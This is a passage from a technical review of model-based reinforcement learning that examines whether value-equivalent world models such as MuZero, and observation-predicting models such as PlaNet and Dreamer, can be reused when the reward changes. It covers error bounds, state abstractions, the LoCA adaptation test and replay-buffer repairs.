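Agarwal and colleagues show that the inverse matrix magnifies a one-step error by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The value error therefore satisfies

$$\max_s |\tilde v'(s) - v'(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \big|\big((\tilde P - P)v'\big)(s)\big|$$

With a discount of 0.9, the factor is 9. The one-step error is 2, so the bound for the swapped model is 18, ten times the actual error of 1.8. The bound is so high because it covers the case where the same error occurs at every step, but the robot passes the junction only once. Every value in the building lies between −1 and 1, so no error could exceed 2.

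An older result, the simulation lemma, bounds the error in value using only the distance between the model's transition probabilities and the true ones. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show why it overestimates the error so much. Its proof adds another error in the probabilities at each step, and after enough steps the sum exceeds the total probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions still overlap, which gives the smallest bound that holds for every environment. For the swapped model, after adjusting for rewards that range from −1 to 1, the old lemma gives a bound of 180 and the new one gives 18.

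A small error that recurs can greatly distort a model's value estimate, though. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the agent never leaves a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the model wrongly predicts a small chance, at each step, of slipping into a state that gives no reward. With a discount of 0.99, the true value is 100, but the model's value is about 50 if the predicted chance of slipping is 1%. The harm therefore depends both on how wrong the model is about part of the environment and on how often a plan passes through that part.

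A value error matters only if it changes what the agent does. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from planning with a wrong model is at most the sum of the model's value errors on two policies, the truly best one and the one that looks best in the model. In the building, each of those errors is 1.8, so the loss could be as high as 3.6. The robot loses 1.8 by going left instead of right. Errors on any other policy do not add to the loss. But under a new reward, the truly best policy may be one that the agent seldom followed during training.

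### Four places where the loss can occur

So far the planner has had the correct new reward. If it uses a learned estimate $\tilde r'$ instead, the error gains a second term:

$$\tilde v' - v' = (I - \gamma \tilde P)^{-1}\Big[(\tilde r' - r') + \gamma(\tilde P - P)v'\Big]$$

A reward predictor that cannot express the new reward contributes to the first term, and wrong dynamics contribute to the second. Merged states can contribute to both. The formula doesn't include the effect of search guided by old values, because it assumes that the planner computes the model's values exactly.

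*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland et al., 2023) relates properly value-equivalent models to a known kind of state abstraction, which merges states if the chosen policies have the same action values in them. L and R meet this condition under the old reward. Once the encoder has merged them, retraining the reward predictor cannot help. The engineer has to retrain the encoder on the original observations, because the camera images show which corridor has the vase and the stored codes don't.

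The swapped model fails even with a perfect reward formula because its dynamics are wrong, so a better predictor of the same reward cannot repair it. A partial exception is a predictor trained only on states the model has imagined, each paired with the reward the robot actually received after the same actions. After "left", the swapped model produces the code for R, but the recorded reward is −1. The predictor therefore learns to assign −1 to the code for R, and the robot at S turns right.

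This works because the swap only exchanged two names. But the predictor is now wrong when the robot starts in R, because the camera image there produces the same code. If training mixes imagined states and encoded images in equal parts, each code receives −1 half the time and 1 half the time, and the tie returns. If the model maps both turns to R, the imagined states are identical, so no predictor can distinguish them.

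A model's dynamics can also be wrong because the agent has little experience of the actions that the new reward favours. He et al. trained 30 MuZero agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. The reward never changed in these experiments, so the errors came from unfamiliar behaviour alone.

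Models that predict observations have this weakness too. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent compares candidate actions by predicting what follows each one. Late in training, agreement on the comparisons with the widest predicted gaps was 53–64% for a world model frozen at the start and 88–93% for one that kept learning. This result comes from one random seed.

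**The reward predictor may be unable to represent the new reward.** Suppose the latent state encodes whether the vase is broken and how much battery is left, and the owner wants to penalize a broken vase only when the battery is low. A predictor that takes a weighted sum of the two cannot represent this rule, but a small neural network can. This is the case that retraining the reward predictor fixes, if the engineer also gives it a form that can represent the rule and has labelled examples of the relevant states.

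Being able to score a new reward can matter as much as good dynamics. *World Action Planner* (2026) compares robots that plan with a world model to robots that imitate demonstrations, and proves that planning has an advantage when there are many tasks. According to the paper, this is because the planner can score any task's reward, not because the imitator lacks information about the dynamics. In the paper's system, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, judges from a final frame whether the robot has completed an unfamiliar task. This method wouldn't work with a model that has no decoder, because it couldn't produce the frame.

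**Search guided by old values and policies.** Suppose the robot has a perfect dynamics model and the correct new reward, but keeps its old value function. A search that looks one step ahead from S stops at L and R, where the old values are both 1, so both turns score 0.9. The search includes the penalty for leaving L only if it goes one step deeper. A larger building would need a deeper search, and retraining the reward predictor wouldn't change the old values used where the search stops.

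MuZero's search is also tied to the old task because it favours actions with high probability under its policy network. Its value function learns only from states MuZero has visited. Wan and colleagues think this is partly why MuZero adapted poorly to a local change of reward in *The LoCA Regret* (2020), which introduced the LoCA test.

Removing the old policy's influence so that the search can explore freely can make planning worse, as results from He et al. suggest. He et al. replaced the learned values at the end of the search with random play inside the model, and ran the search with and without guidance from the policy network. Without guidance, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but far less well than the same search with the true dynamics. With guidance, planning improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar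 Lander. The paper concludes that the policy network also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. Under a new reward, the old policy keeps the search away from the behaviour it needs to find, but removing that policy lets the search reach actions for which the model is inaccurate.

### Do trained networks make these errors?

Value equivalence permits all of these errors but doesn't make any of them inevitable, because the true model is value equivalent too. A trained network may also keep information that its loss doesn't require. For example, images of L and R look different, and the loss doesn't require an encoder to merge them, so the encoder may well give them different codes.

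When several possible dynamics fit the old values, which one the model learns depends on where training starts. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* proves this for a method that recovers a table of transition probabilities from an agent's values. The method converges to whichever best-fitting table is closest to its initial guess. In the vase example, each update would change the probabilities of L and R by the same amount, because the two have the same value, so any difference between them in the initial guess would remain. If the guess made L and R equally likely after either turn, the two turns would tie under the new reward. If the guess happened to lean towards the true dynamics, the robot would turn right.

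The same work reports more encouraging results for the dynamics implied by the values of agents trained to move Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, to different positions. With only four goals, the dynamics were accurate even for variables on which no reward directly depended, such as velocity. This is evidence that values can hold more information than the reward function suggests. But an arm's velocity affects where it will be a moment later, so it affects the value of a state even if the reward depends only on position. The broken vase affects no later reward under the old task, so accurate velocities are weak evidence about whether a network would represent it.

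A test on MuZero is also hard to interpret. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) trained it to reconstruct observations as well as predict rewards, values and policies. The model became slightly more accurate, but the agent's behaviour did not change qualitatively. Perhaps the model already contained most of what reconstruction would have added. Or perhaps the added information was irrelevant to the old reward, as the vase is, and so made no difference to an agent still pursuing that reward.

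A trained model may have knowledge that value equivalence doesn't require, but it may also have errors that value equivalence would rule out. The MuZero models that He and colleagues tested were accurate only over short horizons, even for the policy that had produced their training data, and their errors grew with each further step.

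## Tests of value-based models on new tasks

To test these arguments directly, an experimenter would train a planner's value-equivalent model on one reward, then remove the planner's old value function and policy and give it the full formula for a new reward. The experimenter would then compare its plans with those made using the true dynamics. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do this. Most of the evidence comes from experiments published between 2019 and 2023, each of which covers only part of the question.

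### What a state representation carries over

The oldest of these experiments, in Lehnert and Littman's *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), tests only how an agent merges states. It compares two rules. A value-predictive abstraction merges two states if each action has the same value in both under the best policy for the training task. A reward-predictive abstraction merges them only if every sequence of actions leads to the same expected reward at each step from both.

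The task is a combination lock with three dials, each numbered 0 to 4, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 states. Each of the agent's three actions turns one dial by one digit, and a dial at 4 goes back to 0. In the training lock, the right dial is broken and spins at random after every step. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the left and middle dials both show 4. Since the right dial has no effect on reward, the 25 combinations of the left and middle dials are enough to predict it.

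The states in which the left and middle dials show (3, 1) and (1, 3) are both four turns away from (4, 4), and in both, turning either dial brings the agent one turn closer. Every action therefore has the same value in the two states, so the value-predictive abstraction merges them. The reward-predictive abstraction keeps them separate because one turn of the left dial and three of the middle dial earn the reward from (3, 1) but not from (1, 3).

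Lehnert and Littman then tested the abstractions on two new locks. In the first, the combination is 2 on the left and 3 in the middle, and the left dial turns the other way. The agent should now turn the left dial in (1, 3) and the middle dial in (2, 2), but the value-predictive abstraction gives these states the same code, so the agent has to treat them alike.

The agent kept its old abstraction and learned each new lock by Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience without planning. Averaged over 20 runs on the first new lock, the reward-predictive abstraction worked almost as well as a hand-written rule to ignore the right dial. With the value-predictive abstraction, the agent learned more slowly than an agent that merged no states, and it could not find the best policy.

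In the second new lock, the middle dial spins at random and the combination is 2 on the left and 3 on the right. The right dial now matters, but the reward-predictive abstraction had merged all its positions, and the agent did worse than one that merged nothing. The right dial is like the vase in the building. No sequence of actions in the training lock gives a reward that depends on the dial, so even perfect reward predictions contain no information about its position.

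A representation that keeps only what the agent needs to act well can lose even more. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021) illustrates this with a three-by-three grid in which the agent gets a reward for reaching the right-hand column. Moving right is the best action everywhere, so a single code for all nine cells is enough. If the goal moves to the middle column, an agent with that code can't tell which way to go. An agent with one code per column, which is what predicting rewards requires, can still solve the new task.

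Lehnert and Littman consider MuZero partly value-predictive, because it predicts rewards for a few steps and a value after that. Its five-step reward predictions could distinguish (3, 1) from (1, 3) if its stored play included the same turns from both states. But no reward, value or best action in the training lock depends on the right dial, so MuZero's loss would not penalise a model that left it out.

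In the lock tasks, the way the dials move changes along with the reward, so they don't isolate the effect of a changed reward. They also don't show how often a trained network would merge the wrong states. In a related experiment, Lehnert and Littman forced the 100 cells of a grid into 50 codes. Their value-predictive rule merged cells in different corners, and after the rewards and barriers moved, the agent failed to reach the new goal within 5,000 steps. Their reward-predictive rule merged only neighbouring cells, and the agent could complete the new task quickly. But with 100 codes, neither rule would have had to merge any cells.

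### Whole agents on unseen tasks

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested MuZero itself on Meta-World, a suite of 50 tasks for a robot arm. The ML-10 benchmark trains the agent on 10 tasks, and ML-45 trains it on 45. Both then test it on tasks with reward functions it has never encountered. The agent learned from 50 million frames of camera images. For comparison, Anand and colleagues built a Q-learning agent as similar to MuZero as possible, but without planning.

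They also trained versions of MuZero with an extra loss. One reconstructs the camera image, a contrastive one learns to recognise which future image follows from the current one, and a self-predictive one predicts its own future latent states. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent completed the task. "New" means unseen tasks without further training. "Tuned" means the same tasks after another 10 million frames of training on them.

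| Agent | ML-10 training | ML-10 new | ML-10 tuned | ML-45 training | ML-45 new | ML-45 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 97.6 | 26.5 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 17.7 | 76.7 |
| MuZero, reconstruction | 97.8 | 25.0 | 97.5 | 74.9 | 18.5 | 81.7 |
| MuZero, contrastive | 78.1 | 17.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 77.3 |
| MuZero, self-predictive | 82.5 | 17.8 | 51.3 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 77.2 |
| Q-learning | 85.2 | 6.8 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 10.8 | 78.1 |

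MuZero's success rate fell from 97.6% on the training tasks to 26.5% on new tasks in ML-10, and from 77.2% to 17.7% in ML-45. Q-learning did worse on the new tasks, with 6.8% in ML-10 and 10.8% in ML-45, so a large drop is not unique to agents with value-equivalent models. Small differences in the table mean little because most figures are medians of three training runs, and the ML-10 figures for MuZero with and without reconstruction are medians of only two.

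These results don't test the world model alone, because the agent never received the new reward function. It had to infer the task from the last 15 images and its past rewards. Its reward predictor, value function and policy were all learned from the training tasks. Even with a perfect dynamics model, an agent could fail because it didn't know whether to push an object or pick it up.

Reconstructing images hardly changed success on new tasks, which suggests that information missing from the latent states was not the main problem. The extra losses did help on Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, where the layout changes but the reward rule stays largely the same. MuZero's average score on unseen levels rose from 0.50 to 0.57 with reconstruction, 0.63 with the contrastive loss and 0.64 with self-prediction.

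Procgen experiments also give some evidence about what MuZero's latent states contain. Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct images from these states, without affecting the rest of the agent. In the game Chaser, the decoder could recover the character's precise position from the current latent state, but not from the one MuZero predicted five steps ahead. When MuZero itself was also trained to reconstruct images, the position could be recovered from the predicted state too. MuZero can therefore lose details that matter even for the reward it trained on. Keeping those details did not improve its play in this case, as it scored 0.24 on unseen levels of Chaser with or without reconstruction. The contrastive loss raised the score to 0.89.

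Further training on the new Meta-World tasks brought MuZero's success rates back to 94.1% and 76.7%. Agents that had already trained on other tasks learned faster than agents that started from scratch, which Anand and colleagues describe as weak positive transfer. MuZero also learned faster than Q-learning, though only slightly on ML-45, where Q-learning finished with the higher success rate. Reconstruction gave the highest final success on both benchmarks but did not reduce the total shortfall in success during training. The recovery is little evidence of whether the original model was correct, because fine-tuning could change the model as well as the reward predictor, value function and policy.

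Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. The training data may cover too little of what the new tasks require. Learning from the old tasks may have made the model over-represent features that matter to those tasks, in which case value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new ones. A memory of fifteen images may be too short to work out the task from. During fine-tuning, the agent also still has to discover the reward, even if it already has the right dynamics. The researchers think this exploration could be the main bottleneck.

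The paper cites meta-learning agents, which train to adapt to new tasks from a little experience, as possible support for the last explanation. Two such agents succeeded in 32–40% of episodes on the new tasks. They may have learned better ways to explore, but the comparison is loose because they trained for about eight times as long and received some experience of each new task before the test.

The data alone can make a large difference. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 ways of exploring without a task reward. Rewards from the test tasks did not influence the world model during this stage, so they could not make it favour one task's features. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best agent then reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task itself, although it had not practised the task in the real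 environment. Many other ways of exploring were no better than random actions. These agents used Dreamer, a family of world models that learn mainly from observations, so the result does not show how much of MuZero's drop came from its data.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar plans

He and colleagues left the reward unchanged when they compared MuZero's predicted rewards with the real ones, so their agents had no new task to infer. For a state at time $t$ and a sequence of $h$ actions, they define the model's error as

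$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_t^k \;\right|$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward that the environment gives at each step and $u_t^k$ is the reward that the model predicts. The value network plays no part in this measure, so it cannot hide errors in the model.

From each sampled state, He and colleagues tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and every sequence of four in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Cart Pole has two actions, which makes 256 sequences. In all three environments, errors tended to be larger on sequences the agent seldom chooses, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training. He and colleagues think this may be because the policy becomes more deterministic, so the agent tries fewer alternatives.

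The best policy for a new reward often includes these unlikely sequences, because it may depend on actions that were bad under the old reward. Suppose the new task needs four particular actions in a row, and the old policy chose each of them 5% of the time. The agent would have taken the whole sequence about once in 160,000 attempts, so its model would have almost no data on the plan the agent now needs to evaluate.

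He and colleagues used models from different stages of training to evaluate policies from each stage. Every model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test there covered only five steps, too few for the policies to earn very different rewards. When the researchers extended the test to 50 steps in all three environments, the errors became much larger and the pattern clearer. The longer test was demanding, though, because the models had trained on sequences of at most ten steps.

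These errors also limited planning. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, even when the policy network guided the search, planning with the learned model improved on that network much less than planning with the true dynamics did. In Breakout, more search with the learned model helped, but the result never beat the policy network alone. He et al. speculate that the model may contribute to MuZero's success mainly by giving it a better representation of values and policies. If so, much of the model's benefit to MuZero depends on the reward used in training.

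The experiments show that a model can be unreliable for a new task even when its latent states contain everything the new reward depends on. They provide no evidence about variables that the original reward leaves out, such as the vase, because the three environments are deterministic and the experiments measure only predictions of the original reward.

### Replacing the reward directly

In a 2020 test, MuZero adapted poorly to a local change of reward, which it had to learn from experience. The closest recent experiment replaces the reward formula directly, but in a model that also predicts observations. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) modified DreamerV3 so that its world model also predicts a few named properties of the state, such as the agent's coordinates. The model calculates the reward from these properties alone,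 so an engineer can replace the formula without training a new reward predictor.

Tamassia and colleagues trained an agent to reach the centre of one room in Four Rooms, then gave it the centre of the opposite room as its new goal. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, they moved the target positions. They planned for the new goals by tree search, without a learned value function or policy. When the model had received correct labels for the properties throughout training, the search succeeded in 75.6% of episodes, compared with 79.3% for the same search with a perfect simulator. The difference is about five of 135 episodes, so most of the failures seem to come from the limited search. When the model had received labels for only some states, the search succeeded in 69.6% of episodes.

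Without the labels, the model can learn any assignment of properties that works for the training task. Tamassia and colleagues warn that a new formula could then reward the wrong states, as happens when a model swaps the two corridors. They did not test MuZero or TD-MPC2, so the experiment does not show whether adding labelled properties would make a value-equivalent model as easy to reuse.

Ordinary DreamerV3 was tested by relabelling its stored experience with the new reward, then training a new reward predictor and policy. It adapted in only one of five environments, and only when the whole world model was retrained as well. In two of the others, it had not reliably learned the original task, so those failures are weak evidence about whether the world model can be reused. In the remaining two, it had learned the original task but still failed on the new one, even though its model was trained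 to reconstruct observations.

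## Models that predict observations, and replanning after the reward changes

The most direct way to keep the vase in a robot's world model is to train the model to predict what the camera sees. If the encoder gives L and R the same code, the training loss rises, because the model can draw only one picture from each code, and that picture will be wrong about the vase in at least one corridor. When the owner changes the reward, an engineer can train a new reward predictor on the latent states and let the agent replan with the old dynamics.

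The loss penalizes a model more for omitting the vase when the vase takes up more of the image. If the vase covers 4 × 4 pixels of a 64 × 64 image, it takes up 0.4% of the pixels, and a model with limited capacity could reduce its loss more by predicting the carpet accurately.

### How PlaNet and Dreamer use the reward

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built an early agent of this kind, PlaNet, which controls simulated robots from camera images. It has an encoder, latent dynamics, a reward predictor and an image decoder. Its successor, Dreamer, uses the same model. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) gives the objective, which training maximises, as

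$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ln q(o_t|z_t) + \ln q(r_t|z_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t|z_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)\,\big\|\,\tilde p(z_t|z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent state, $o_t$ the image and $r_t$ the reward. The first two terms are high when the decoder and the reward predictor assign a high probability to what the agent observed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much two distributions differ. The KL term, weighted by $\beta$, compares the latent state the encoder infers from the new image with the one the dynamics $\tilde p$ predicted without that image. This trains the dynamics to predict what the camera will show.

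PlaNet needs the decoder only for training. To act, it samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, adds up the reward that the model predicts for each, and fits a new sampling distribution to the best 100. After ten rounds, it takes the first action and searches again. It has no policy network or value function, so once an engineer has replaced the reward predictor, the planner has no remaining bias towards the old task. However, PlaNet ignores every reward beyond its 12 steps. Dreamer accounts for later rewards by training a policy and a value function on imagined sequences of latent states. Both still depend on the old reward after it changes, but the agent can retrain them on imagined sequences without acting in the real environment.

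Even in PlaNet, the old reward influences the dynamics. One way it does so is through the reward term in the objective, because errors in predicted reward help train the encoder and the dynamics, as they do in TD-MPC2. This effect seems small. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, tested the agent without letting reward errors train those parts of the model. Scores rose on 15 games, fell on 22 and stayed level on 18. The images evidently supply most of the training signal, although the scores were for the original reward, not a new one.

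The reward also influences which data the agent collects. PlaNet gathers most of its training episodes by planning for the current reward. When Hafner and colleagues had it collect data with random actions instead, it did worse on all six tasks, and it needed the planned episodes to succeed on three. But episodes collected for one reward may lack data needed for another.

### Exploring before the task is known

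Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, removed both influences with an agent called Plan2Explore. It first explores without any task reward and trains a model like PlaNet's on what it sees. To decide where to go, it also trains five small networks to predict the encoding of the next image from the current latent state and action. The agent's reward for exploring is the variance of their predictions:

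$$D(z,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(z,a) - \bar\mu(z,a)\big)^2, \qquad K = 5$$

where $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average of all five. The networks start from different random weights, so they disagree about unfamiliar situations and come to agree as data accumulate. If a lamp in a corridor flickers at random, they all end up predicting its average brightness. Their disagreement then disappears, even though the lamp is as unpredictable as ever. An agent with a reward for prediction error would keep watching the lamp. Plan2Explore trains its exploration policy on imagined sequences, so it can head for places where it expects disagreement without having visited them first.

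After exploring, the agent receives a reward function. It labels its stored experience with the new rewards, trains a reward predictor on the labels, and trains a policy and a value function in imagination. Sekar and colleagues call this zero-shot because the agent doesn't need to act in the environment again. Touati and colleagues' stricter definition would exclude it. On 20 control tasks with camera images, Plan2Explore almost matched a Dreamer agent that had received the task reward throughout. When it could also collect a few episodes with the task reward after about 1,000 episodes of exploration, it adapted quickly and performed about as well as Dreamer. Sekar and colleagues ran each experiment with only three random seeds.

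Keller and colleagues took this further in 2026 by comparing ways to explore. On 25 control tasks in which the agent reads its joints directly instead of using a camera, many of the agents that had explored without a task reward scored as well as an agent trained on the task. In one experiment, which comes close to a pure change of reward, the agents explored in an environment built for teaching a two-legged walker to stand, then trained separate policies in imagination for standing, walking and running. The body and the dynamics are the same in all three tasks.

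The best kind of model for this transfer depended on the input. With camera images, reconstruction worked particularly well, at least for agents that explored out of curiosity or to visit rare states. With joint readings, a model without a decoder could also transfer well when trained only to keep its latent states consistent with the encoder's output. A model can therefore be useful for new rewards without reconstructing observations, as long as something other than the reward trains its latent states.

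Good planning in a fixed model can also interfere with later learning. In Craftax, more policy training in imagination improved the agent's first attempts at the task, but could then make it worse at learning from real experience.

All these agents explored before they had a task, and the experimenters told them when a new task began. An agent already at work may not have had a chance to explore first, and may not be told when its task changes.

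### The Local Change Adaptation test

The LoCA test copies an idea from neuroscience, where researchers infer from behaviour whether a person or a rodent is planning with a model or following a habit. A habit changes only where the subject has new experience, while a subject with a model can work out how a local change affects its choices elsewhere. In the LoCA test, the agent receives no signal that the reward has changed.

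| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at T1 | 4 | 1 |
| Reward at T2 | 2 | 2 |
| Where training episodes start | anywhere | only in the zone around T1 |
| Where test episodes start | anywhere | anywhere |

In Wan and colleagues' version, an agent passes if it comes close to the best possible return in both phases. If it never masters the first task, the test is inconclusive, because the agent's problem may be unrelated to adaptation.

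*The LoCA Regret* used an earlier version with a third phase, in which the agent trains on the new reward throughout the environment. The agent's regret is the number of training steps in this phase, weighted by the share of test episodes that fail to reach T2 in time. An agent that has already adapted fully has a regret of 0. The main experiment used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. MuZero's regret was 2,240 steps at its best setting, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method. MuZero's training had clearly helped it adapt, but it still had much to relearn, even on a simple task. Doubling the number of simulations in its search made little difference.

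Experiments in 2020 could not establish whether PlaNet replans after the reward changes, because it could not learn the first task. This was probably because its planning horizon was too short. An episode of Mountain Car takes 80–120 steps, while the sparse-reward tasks that PlaNet had solved took 10–15.

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a version of the Reacher arm task with two targets in opposite corners. They gave PlaNet a longer horizon of 50 steps and 4,000 candidate sequences. Both agents learned the first task and failed to adapt to the second.

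PlaNet's failure shows that predicting observations is not enough to make an agent adapt. PlaNet learns from images and has no value function or policy that could still reflect the old task. Both end points give a reward in the first task, so even a model trained only on rewards and values has to represent them. The agents must therefore be failing for some reason other than missing information of the kind a value-equivalent model would leave out, such as the vase.

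### Why the agents fail

Wan and colleagues identify four causes. Their small grid experiment already showed two of them: values that change only in the states an agent visits, and predictions that depend on the old policy.

MuZero's values go out of date because it trains on stored experience. Whenever it visits a state, it saves the value its search computed there and later uses that value as a training target. After the change, the agent no longer visits states outside the zone around T1, so the targets for those states still reflect a reward of 4.

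*The LoCA Regret* used a grid environment to measure the harm from policy-dependent predictions. It tested models that predict one, two or five steps ahead from a single action. The table shows each agent's regret on the new task, with and without the first two phases of training.

| Steps predicted | Regret from scratch | Regret after the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 40,250 | 24,870 |
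| 5 | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Predicting further ahead helped an agent that started from scratch, but made earlier training less useful. The five-step model had no measurable benefit from learning the old task and seeing the change at T1. It had learned to predict what happens to an agent that goes to T1, which helps little in finding a way to T2.

PlaNet's model predicts one step at a time for any action, and the agent has no value function to leave out of date. Its failure, like DreamerV2's, came from the experience on which it trained its reward predictor. If the agent keeps all its data, some of the labels for T1 are 4 and others are 1. Suppose a share $p$ of them are old and the predictor returns the average:

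$$4p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 3p$$

The predicted reward for T1 is greater than 2, the reward at T2, whenever more than a third of the T1 labels are old. As long as that is the case, even a perfect planner would keep going to T1 from most of the environment. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found that DreamerV2 predicted about 2.5 for T1 at the end of the second phase, which is what an even mixture of old and new labels would give.

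Old reward labels can remain in the replay buffer for a long time. DreamerV3 has a replay capacity of 5 million, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). In Wan and colleagues' experiment, a DreamerV2 agent that kept its old data still chose the worse target after regaining access to the whole environment, even with much longer training.

Deleting the old data leads to forgetting. Wan and colleagues emptied the store at the start of the second phase and refilled it with 50 random episodes. DreamerV2 then predicted the right reward at T1, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. This method also requires someone to tell the agent when the reward changes.

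A store of intermediate size does not solve the problem either. On a small grid, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found that agents with large stores came close to the best possible return for a while after the change, when new labels for T1 greatly outnumbered the old ones and the agents still had data from elsewhere. Their performance fell again as the old data disappeared.

The image of T1 is the same before and after the reward change, so predicting images more accurately cannot correct the reward predicted for T1. An engineer who has the new reward formula can relabel the whole store, which removes the conflict between old and new labels. But relabeling does not guarantee that the agent will adapt, as DreamerV3's failures in Tamassia and colleagues' experiments show.

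### Three repairs

Wan and colleagues built an agent that passes the test by avoiding neural networks. It is a Dyna agent, meaning that it learns a model and uses simulated experience from it to update its value function. It describes each state by a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and computes values as weighted sums of them. Learning about one region therefore hardly affects predictions elsewhere. The model predicts only the average features of the next state, which is enough for planning because the next state's average value depends only on those averages.

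Linear Dyna, an existing agent with this design, had failed. It planned from artificial inputs with a single active feature, which did not correspond to any real state. Wan and colleagues made it plan from stored descriptions of states it had visited, after which it came close to the best return on Mountain Car, including in versions where up to half the actions had random effects. The store had to be large. Otherwise, experience from the zone around T1 would fill it and planning would neglect everywhere else. A version with neural networks did not adapt well at any setting they tried.

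Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues instead changed which data a neural agent discards. When the agent records a new experience and already has enough from nearby states, it deletes the oldest of those. In the second phase, new experience at T1 therefore replaces old experience at T1, while the data about T2 remain. The agent needs no signal that the reward has changed.

To decide which states are nearby, the method trains a network on early experience with random actions. The network maps each state $s$ to a list of numbers $f(s)$, called an embedding. Training places the embeddings of states one action apart close together and pushes those of other states apart. Two states count as neighbours if the distance $\|f(s) - f(s')\|$ is below a chosen threshold.

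With this change, a neural Dyna agent passed the test on Mountain Car and on a small grid that it observed through images. On Mountain Car it did so with about 30,000 stored samples, while an ordinary agent failed even with all 4.5 million.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of experience, so deleting single steps would leave gaps. The method instead keeps the whole sequence and removes only the outdated reward labels. The old images and actions can still train the dynamics model, because the environment's dynamics haven't changed, while the reward predictor isn't trained on the steps without labels. Both agents passed the test on Reacher, and DreamerV2 also passed when the targets moved between episodes. Models that learn from images can therefore adapt to a changed reward, despite these agents' earlier failure.

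The method has so far worked only under fairly easy conditions. Random actions were enough to learn which states were close together, only the reward changed, and reaching a target in Reacher took about 25 actions. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues expect that tasks requiring longer plans may also need changes to how DreamerV2 plans.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) makes adaptation faster by dividing the model into parts. The agent groups states by the reward they give and keeps a separate reward predictor for each group. In the LoCA test, it consistently formed three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. A classifier flags rewards that don't fit what the agent has seen before. The agent then deletes the stored labels for the affected group and retrains only that group's reward predictor, with the encoder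 and the dynamics frozen.

The agent also trains on equal amounts of data from each group. Otherwise, the large amount of new experience at T1 could bias the model even if the agent kept its data about T2.

Agents with separate reward predictors adapted much faster than agents using the 2023 method in the same four environments. The agents with separate predictors needed about as much memory and time as ordinary agents, whereas keeping a complete model for each group took three times as much of both. Alver and colleagues report similar results when rewards were noisy and when the zone around T1 also became slippery after the change.

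Grouping states by reward makes this repair depend on the first task. In the building, L and R originally give the same reward, so they would probably fall into the same group. When the owner starts to penalise leaving L, the agent would also discard its reward labels for R, although nothing there has changed. If the encoder had already merged the two corridors, freezing it would keep them merged.

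## How many reward functions determine the dynamics

An agent trained on one reward can confuse L and R because the two corridors have the same value. A second reward that penalises breaking the vase would give them different values, so a model that swaps them would get some values wrong. Each further reward constrains the dynamics more, until perhaps only the true dynamics are consistent with the agent's values, policies and rewards. The dynamics are then called identifiable. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), Letcher, Fellows and colleagues work out how many rewards this takes for model-free agents, which learn values and policies but no explicit model. The results are also relevant to value-equivalent models, because a model that reproduces an agent's values has to satisfy the same equations.

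### From action values to transition probabilities

Suppose the agent has learned action values $Q_g(s,a)$ for several reward functions $r_g$, which Letcher and colleagues call goals. They pay each reward on arrival in a state, so arriving in $s'$ is worth the reward there plus the discounted value of carrying on:

$$M_g(s') = r_g(s') + \gamma\, v_g(s')$$

Here $v_g$ is the value of the policy that the agent follows for goal $g$. The value of an action is the average worth of the states it may lead to:

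$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, M_g(s')$$

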